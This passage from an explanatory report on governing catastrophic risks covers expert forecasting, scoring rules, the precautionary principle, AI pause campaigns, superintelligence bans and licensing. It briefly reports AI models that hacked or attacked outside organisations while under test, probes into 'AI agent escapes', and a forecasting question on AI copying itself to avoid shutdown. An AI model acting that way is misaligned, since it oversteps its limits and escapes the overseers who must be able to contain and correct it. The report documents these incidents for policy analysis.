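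Kemp and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents, who reduced 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. At the workshop, whoever had proposed an issue had to stay silent until three others had spoken, to avoid biasing the discussion. The organisers changed the 2017 method only by secretly appointing devil's advocates, because most forecasting methods are bad at identifying unlikely events with very large effects. Two people were told to propose speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the first pair's nine issues reached the final list, compared with about one for an average pair of participants.

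Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the discussion. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. Some of the movement may instead be due to a change in who voted, since 13 of the 38 participants could not attend the workshop and the second vote came from a smaller group. Even if participants did change their minds, their new judgments were not necessarily better.

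The two lists also differ greatly. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to a wider definition of bioengineering, new research, and a group of participants that was half new. They accept that the issues reflect who took part. Anyone using a scan to look for existential hazards should therefore worry about who was absent. Industry, policymakers and poorer countries were under-represented even in 2020.

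### Checking the hits

By 2020 some of the issues on the first list had become news. Wintle and colleagues had expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had since announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. The panel badly misjudged the timing of adaptable "platform" technologies against pandemics, which it had put more than ten years away. Less than three years later, developers were testing Covid-19 vaccines based on platforms built for influenza, SARS and Ebola.

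The fullest check is *Ten Years On*, which reviewed the 15 topics from Sutherland's first global conservation scan, in 2009, a decade later. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result for topics chosen because they were poorly known. But the scanners were assessing their own work, and this kind of tally leaves out any important development that nobody proposed in 2009, which is the most serious omission when the risk is existential.

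The conservation scan still appears every year, and BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* reports 15 new issues. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, presented the 2017 bioengineering scan to the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention and later to scientific advisers at the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Such scans give officials a list of issues to look into, without probabilities. Kemp and colleagues chose not to publish their 20 issues in ranked order, to avoid suggesting more precision than they had.

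### Scoring a forecast

Estimating how likely a hazard is requires numbers, and numbers can be marked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a virologist gives an 80 per cent chance that a certain laboratory will report an accidental infection this year. If it does, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. (Some versions, including the formula in Hanea and colleagues, add the matching error for the event not happening, which doubles all these figures.)

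The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the virologist believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, she should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging.

Accuracy partly depends on calibration, which means that four in five of the events to which a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance should happen. But where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. Hanea and colleagues therefore also measure informativeness, or how far forecasts lie from 50 per cent. They warn that average Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because some sets of questions are easier than others.

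Accuracy is harder to measure when probabilities are very small. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1 per cent while another says 0.1 per cent. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.000081. It would take roughly two thousand independent questions of this kind to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalises the second forecaster much more when the rare event occurs, but telling them apart would still take about a thousand questions. A good record on elections and oil prices is therefore weak evidence that someone can distinguish a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 0.1 per cent risk.

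### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a disaster. One says 20 per cent and the other four say 0.1 per cent. Taking the mean gives a group forecast of 4.08 per cent, about forty times the median, or middle estimate, of 0.1 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 0.3 per cent.

The choice between the mean and the median can decide the policy. If a precaution costs one-hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 1 per cent, so the group would take it if it used the mean but not if it used the median. The median protects the group from a crank or a misplaced decimal point, since the odd one out could say 90 per cent without changing it. But if that expert knows of a mechanism the others have never considered, using the median discards the group's most valuable information. The IDEA protocol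 helps somewhat, because the other four have to hear the fifth expert's reasons before they answer again. If they still say 0.1 per cent, the case for the median is stronger than it was before the discussion.

Organisers can also weight experts' judgements by past performance. In the Cooke protocol, experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the judgements of those who do well count for more. This has improved estimates of measurable quantities. But when experts estimate the probabilities of events, organisers need many more test questions to measure skill reliably, and experts tire of answering them.

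Hanea and colleagues looked for substitutes, giving extra weight to people who, for instance, explained their reasoning well, engaged more or were willing to change their minds. They tested the resulting formulas on three sets of real forecasts. Most formulas beat the plain mean and median, but most also performed very similarly to one another. One dataset concerned whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, so it is far from certain that the same weights would suit forecasts of unprecedented disasters.

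### Measuring the value of a crux

Combining estimates conceals why people disagree, so the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative individual cruxes are. In its example, someone puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent and finds a crux with a 20 per cent chance of coming true. Her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent if it does and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't.

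Her estimates are consistent only if the present one equals the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, she would already have reason to change her mind. They meet this condition, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 1.24 + 23.76 = 25.

The value of the crux is how much she can expect it to improve her forecast, as a share of the improvement from an oracle who tells her whether the catastrophe will happen. With a forecast of 25 per cent, her expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Learning the answer to the crux would reduce it to about 0.1787 on average, while the oracle would reduce it to zero, so the crux has just under 5 per cent of the oracle's value. The logarithmic score also gives about 5 per cent.

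The Institute pairs her with a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent. His crux also has a 20 per cent chance of coming true, and his estimate would rise to 3.37 per cent if it did and fall to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. His crux has about 9 per cent of the value of an oracle by the logarithmic score, but little more than 1 per cent by the Brier score, which changes little when one small probability is replaced by another.

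A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer. Suppose these two people, who begin 24 percentage points apart, had the same crux. The gap would shrink to 2.8 points if the crux came true and widen to 29.3 if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average gap is still 24 points. When two people agree on how likely a crux is, the gap between them should not be expected to narrow. It can narrow on average only if they assign the crux different probabilities, so that the result surprises one of them more than the other. The Institute measures this narrowing separately, as the "value of discrimination", and the best question from its adversarial collaboration on AI risk would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

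### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

Some disputes are about what ought to happen, so no later event can show who was right. The policy Delphi adapts the Delphi method to such questions by drawing out the range of opinion instead of pressing for consensus. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues conducted a policy Delphi on the European Union's regulation of AI, and they published it in December 2025.

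Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, for a total of 29 respondents. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaigning organisations. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The first round's questions were mainly about how likely and desirable various developments were, and the second round's were about particular policies.

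Some 86 per cent of respondents thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Four-fifths expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. When asked how to keep the EU's AI Act from going out of date, 84 per cent considered it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the law. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products before they have to comply fully with the law. Respondents also considered citizen participation desirable, but ranked it last when they had to order their priorities.

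Four-fifths also opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, though this finding would carry more weight if the panel had included more people from industry. The organisers also departed from normal Delphi practice by giving the panel only general findings from the first round and letting new people join for the second. Respondents therefore had little chance to revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Ojanen and colleagues defend this as a way to gather more diverse views, which it is, but the result is closer to two linked surveys than to deliberation.

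### Questions that nobody can score in time

The main objection to these methods is that they depend on feedback, which is unavailable for the most important questions. If someone forecasts a 5 per cent risk of extinction by 2100, nobody will be able to score the forecast for decades, and nobody will be left to score it if extinction happens. On this view, a precise probability that can't be scored is still only an opinion.

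Advocates of forecasting reply that long-range questions are related to others that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030, such as whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. By then it should be clear which participants predicted the first few years better. Eminent people at conferences seldom have their predictions tested this way. But the Institute leaves open how far accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in someone's forecasts for 2100. Someone might be excellent at predicting the next few years of a technology and still be wrong about a danger that appears only later.

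The other reply, which Tetlock and three colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), is to score people by agreement with their peers. Each forecaster predicts the answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and scores higher the closer the prediction is. If the groups cannot confer, and each expects the other to aim at the truth, a forecaster's best prediction of the other group's answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a related incentive. The tournament's 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) had reason to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

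Scoring forecasts by agreement gives immediate results and discourages careless answers, but it cannot detect an error that everybody shares. It also penalises an expert who says 20 per cent when four colleagues say 0.1 per cent. If she expects that her reasons will not reach or persuade the other group, her best strategy is to say 0.1 per cent as well.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should plan for AI disasters without estimating how likely each one is. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations for it did not allow for the symptomless spread of Covid-19. They propose that governments assemble a wide range of disaster scenarios and favour measures that would help in many of them or protect cheaply against the worst.

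That is sensible advice for preparing a response, since a power to shut down a data centre, for example, may be useful in several emergencies. It is less helpful to a funder deciding whether a particular experiment is too dangerous to run. Experts must also still choose the scenarios and judge whether each measure would work. In the pilot, the research team did both itself, and rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, each once or twice.

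## Moratoria and the precautionary principle

If nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 0.1 per cent risk, a funder has no sound estimate to justify approving a dangerous experiment. Advocates of moratoria conclude that the experiment should wait. Their argument is mainly about how to act while the evidence is inconclusive.

### The burden of proof

Most research and products are legal until somebody shows that they do harm, so work goes ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. This default is tolerable for a harm that people can notice and stop, but conclusive evidence of an irreversible harm may arrive only with the harm itself. Advocates of stopping first would therefore instead require anyone who wanted to proceed to show beforehand that the work was acceptably safe.

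Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends this reversal partly as a way to produce information. A company that may sell a chemical until a regulator proves it harmful has little reason to test it. When Sachs wrote, the US Toxic Substances Control Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove "unreasonable risk" before restricting a chemical, so basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. Drug companies test new medicines because they have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling them. Sachs also argues on moral grounds that people who create risks for others owe them a justification.

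The case is at least as strong for dangerous research. The scientists who propose an experiment understand it best and will get much of the credit if it succeeds, but nearly all the harm from a global accident would fall on other people. Scientists also tend to trust their own experiments more than their colleagues', as several Asilomar organisers noticed.

### Weak and strong forms of the principle

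The precautionary principle has many versions, and only some of them shift the burden of proof. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when damage might be serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

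This wording removes one excuse for inaction. It does not require anyone to halt anything, and it leaves open who has to prove what. A government could accept that uncertainty is no excuse and still decide that a moratorium would cost too much.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) collects several stronger versions of the principle. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat to health or the environment, even one that is neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on marine pollution went further and held that if the worst case is serious enough,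 even a small doubt about safety is enough reason to stop an activity.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, sorts the versions by what they would have regulators do:

- regulate a risk of substantial harm even though the evidence is uncertain;
- keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm;
- require the best available technology unless the operator shows that there is no appreciable risk;
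- prohibit the activity unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk.

Only the prohibition is a moratorium. The graded containment that scientists adopted at Asilomar is closer to a technology requirement, because most experiments could continue in a suitable laboratory.

### Risks on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, calling them a truism, but rejects the strong ones because they lead "in no direction at all". Halting an activity also creates risks. For example, a country that refuses nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. If the principle forbids every step that might do serious harm, it forbids both building the reactor and refusing to build it.

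On this view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and neglect the rest. Sunstein explains this neglect with findings from behavioural economics. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, they wrongly assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. He also cites research showing that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease. Both can call themselves precautionary, so the principle cannot determine which risks they take seriously.

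Sachs replies that shifting the burden of proof does not mean eliminating all risk. A law could let people proceed once they had shown that the benefits of an activity outweighed its harms, and a virologist could then argue that a halt would delay a vaccine. This answers the objection that the principle would block all activity, because sufficient evidence of net benefit would always allow an activity to proceed. It does not settle who should carry the burden when the evidence is poor on both sides. Someone who believes that delay will cause deaths can fairly ask why the advocates of delay should not have to prove their case instead.

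### A version limited to catastrophe

Sunstein himself argues for a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that special precautions against the worst case make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) considers when such a principle would apply, with artificial intelligence (AI) as one example. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

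The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses a simple choice to illustrate maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Option A brings either $100 or a gunshot wound, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B. But if the chance of the gunshot were known to be one in ten million, and the slap were almost certain, A might be better. Maximin is therefore a poor rule whenever people have usable probabilities.

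Gardiner takes three conditions for using the precautionary principle from the political philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the risky option has a possible outcome that one can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Jeroen Hopster notes that other philosophers set the same kind of minimum, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, anyone could stop any experiment by describing how it might lead to doomsday.

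This version avoids the objection when only going ahead could cause a catastrophe. An experiment that might end civilisation, and would otherwise yield modest scientific findings, meets all three conditions. The principle is less helpful when a halt could also be disastrous. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, create uncertain risks of its own, or give up benefits so large that he calls them potential "miracles".

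With AI, the most disputed condition is that people would give up little by halting development. If curing major diseases or preventing the next pandemic required the most advanced systems, forgoing them would be a serious loss. Many supporters of a halt reply that narrower, more controllable AI tools could provide most of the benefits. Whether they could is central to the whole argument and is mainly a technical question.

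### Who imposes a moratorium, and when it ends

Researchers can agree on a moratorium among themselves, as biologists did in 1974 and as some now urge for mirror life. Funders can impose one by withholding money, as the US government has done for certain virus experiments. Legislatures can make the work a crime. Governments can bind one another by treaty, which reaches the most people but takes the longest to arrange. Researchers and funders can act much faster, but a privately funded researcher who doesn't want to cooperate can ignore both.

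A moratorium may restrict a method, a quantity or a result. The 1974 moratorium named two kinds of experiment, so any biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI system is also easy to apply in advance. A ban on systems above some level of ability is closer to what people fear, but developers may not know whether a system exceeds that level until they have built it.

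The exit condition matters more than either, because it determines what happens if people cannot agree.

| Exit condition | Who must act to change the default | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Those who want the halt to continue | Work resumes |
| A finding that the work is safe | Those who want to proceed | The halt continues |
| Public consent | Those who want to proceed | The halt continues |
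| New rules or a new regulator | The government | The halt continues |
| None | Those who want the law repealed | The halt is permanent |

A moratorium with an end date is a pause, and when it expires, the burden of proof returns to those who want to extend it. A moratorium that lasts until the technology is found safe keeps the burden on those who want to proceed. It is effectively a ban if the required evidence is impossible to obtain or if nobody has the authority to declare it sufficient. It can also become a ban if it forbids the experiments that would provide the evidence.

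### Using the time

Deliberation can help to determine whether a danger is real, but it does not stop anyone from working in the meantime. A moratorium stops the work without resolving that question. The two were complementary at Asilomar, because the halt kept the riskiest work from overtaking the discussion.

Economists would describe such a pause as an option, which means giving something up now to keep a choice open. Sunstein recommends taking one when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. Suppose an experiment would bring a benefit worth 10 if it is safe and a loss worth 1,000 if it is not, and has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 on average, so abandoning the experiment, which is worth 0, would be better. Now suppose that a year's halt causes a loss of 1 and gives researchers an even chance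 of finding out whether the experiment is safe. They proceed only if they learn that it is, so the halt is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 on average, more than either alternative. But if nobody investigates during the year, the halt is worth −1, and they face the same choice as before.

### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write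 shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

The letter called for a pause of at least six months, but it also said that powerful systems should be developed only when people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which nobody could expect to establish in six months. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers conceded that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than that, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. They cited Asilomar as a precedent, but the biologists of 1974 had a conference to prepare for and only a handful of laboratories to persuade, while the AI letter set no date or place for negotiations.

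The pause did not happen, and developers went on to train much more powerful systems. By July 2026 OpenAI had reached its GPT-5.6 series. The letter did draw early attention to the issue. Its organisers reported that in the same week UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework for ethical AI. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposed licensing for AI in another letter.

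### The 2025 statement

The next major appeal dropped the date. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would not lift it before there is both:

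1. "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers included conservatives such as Steve Bannon among the signatories partly to appeal to President Trump's movement. The Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

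The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. The vote at Asilomar, with four or five people opposed, would presumably count as broad consensus, but a larger minority of respected scientists could block superintelligence development until they were persuaded. Public buy-in is no easier to define. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Institute released that poll to support its campaign, and a national poll could not show whether the rest of the world consented.

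Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is accurate if someone can find a way to control superintelligence. However, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no technical solution is in sight. If so, the proposal would in effect be a ban. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected that a reasonable version would not substantially affect AI development over the next few years, because it would apply only to work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

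### Proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence, with no condition for lifting the ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a forced and permanent dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

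Their definition of superintelligence is much broader than the one in the 2025 statement. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The 2023 letter had already described AI systems as becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, so a court might find that the ban covered products already on sale. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

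In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international agreement. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* supports the bill and argues that slowing development alone would do nothing about the risk of extinction. That is true only if people learn nothing useful about controlling AI in the extra time. A coalition has also called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, the most advanced systems, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that calls to halt the AI race were still growing in late November 2026.

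### Enforcement, rivals and a later rush

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce these proposals. Fortune (2023) noted that the first letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. The problem was still unsolved three years later. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report on AI company employees' appeal for the means to slow development, says that any such scheme must settle what triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end. It adds that developers can train models with infrastructure that is hard to monitor internationally.

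The organisers of the 2023 letter replied that their request concerned very few companies and that computing power is a good proxy for how powerful a system will be. A regulator could therefore set a threshold and track large concentrations of computers. This is more practical than testing for superintelligence, though a fixed threshold would become less useful if developers could build equally capable systems with less computing power.

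Unequal compliance is a harder problem. If careful developers stop and reckless ones continue, the lead passes to the people least likely to use it well. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. That reply is reasonable for a short pause, but not for a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree, which could take decades. Supporters of a long halt therefore rely on international agreement, and Sanders and Casar would add export controls. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, argues that even the leading military powers have an interest in such an agreement, because they could lose control of their own systems. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. The difficulty with this condition is that each developer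 can wait for the others to go first. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the situation required practical solutions.

Developers might also rush ahead after a halt. While they wait, chips may become cheaper and algorithms better. If the largest affordable training run doubled in size every year, the first run after a three-year halt could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Developers would skip the intermediate systems, in which they might have found and corrected problems while the stakes were lower. A fixed end date makes this worse because everyone knows when development will resume.

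One remedy is to lift the halt gradually. The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Regulators could raise such a limit in steps and stop if a new system proved dangerous. Sanders and Casar would instead end their general pause by requiring federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system.

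## Licensing, liability and international bodies

Sanders and Casar's plan to require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced AI system is an example of licensing. The best argument for binding rules is that people can ignore advice, as the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 discovered when a user undid their precaution. A law also applies to researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, and to companies that take it seriously but expect their rivals to ignore it.

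Legal powers also help authorities obtain information. Conference organisers can only invite a company to describe its tests, while an authority can demand the results, send inspectors and punish anyone who lies or refuses. If the company needs approval before it can proceed, the authority can also withhold it until the evidence is good enough. This is important for existential risks because punishing people after they break a rule, as most regulation does, is too late.

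### How licensing works for medicines

A company needs a licence to sell a new drug in the US, in the form of approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug is legally "new" unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective for its proposed use. The company must also apply before testing such a drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object.

The company then has to supply the evidence. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then usually on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and finally on thousands. FDA scientists examine the data, and inspectors can visit the trial sites and the factory. Approval comes with conditions, such as what the label must say, which doctors may prescribe the drug, or what further studies the company must carry out. The FDA can withdraw approval if later evidence shows the drug is unsafe. Anyone who sells an unapproved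 drug risks losing the stock and, in serious cases, going to prison.

The thalidomide case is the classic argument for putting the burden of proof on the applicant. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. After reports of nerve damage, she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey could withhold approval without proving that the drug harmed unborn children, because the company had to show that it was safe.

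Drug trials work because only a few people take the drug at first, so a bad result harms only them. An authority that licensed work carrying an existential risk would have to rely on indirect evidence instead, such as tests of components, experiments with weakened organisms or measurements of what an AI system can do in confinement.

### The proposal to license frontier AI

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements and risk assessments before deployment, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing regime. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also testified in favour. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers to test their models, manage their risks and report incidents to hold a licence.

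In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most capable models needed special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to stop once a model is in wide use, and copies can spread quickly. They considered self-regulation useful for developing standards but not sufficient protection.

Anderljung and colleagues described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, in that a developer would have to meet safety standards before releasing a model widely. These standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release. But thieves might steal a model before its release, and companies often use new models internally for some time first. They therefore also considered a development licence, for which a company might have to secure its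 models against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Regulation at this stage has precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly in the United States, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and admit inspectors.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin by developing standards and gathering information. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might impose a burden out of proportion to the risk, so they did not recommend it. They also worried that premature rules would be hard to change, and reliable tests for dangerous abilities did not yet exist.

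Events in 2026 strengthened the case for licensing development as well as deployment. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. A deployment licence would not have covered these incidents, because the developers were still testing the models.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill from Sanders and Casar as in effect a permit system for training AI, run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department's head would decide what counts as "advanced" AI, could move the threshold as the technology changed, and would have complete access to developers' data centres and computer systems. The department could also bar individuals from the industry for ten years.

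The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is milder. The government would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, but not the companies themselves (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers could therefore continue unless the government could justify stopping them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to add audits and disclosure where AI systems help to build their successors. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

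### The law in December 2026

None of the main measures now in place for frontier AI requires a licence. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

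The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings might follow in December or January, though a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

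It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. The Italian report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from Punto Informatico, says some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official replied that the rules would apply once a model had left the test environment and affected the European market. Even on this broad reading, the Commission would gain authority over such a model only after its containment had failed.

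In the United States, the strongest binding rules come from the states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is mainly a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. California has a similar law, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls these the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. None of them created a licensing system. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, criticized the country's lack of frontier AI licensing, compulsory independent testing before deployment and legal authority to halt dangerous work.

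The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a promise. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company undertook to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

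An outside audit improves on a company's own assurances if the auditor has enough access and is free to criticise. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord's signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company that breaks its promise also faces no legal penalty under the accord. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

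### Liability, an international agency and protective technology

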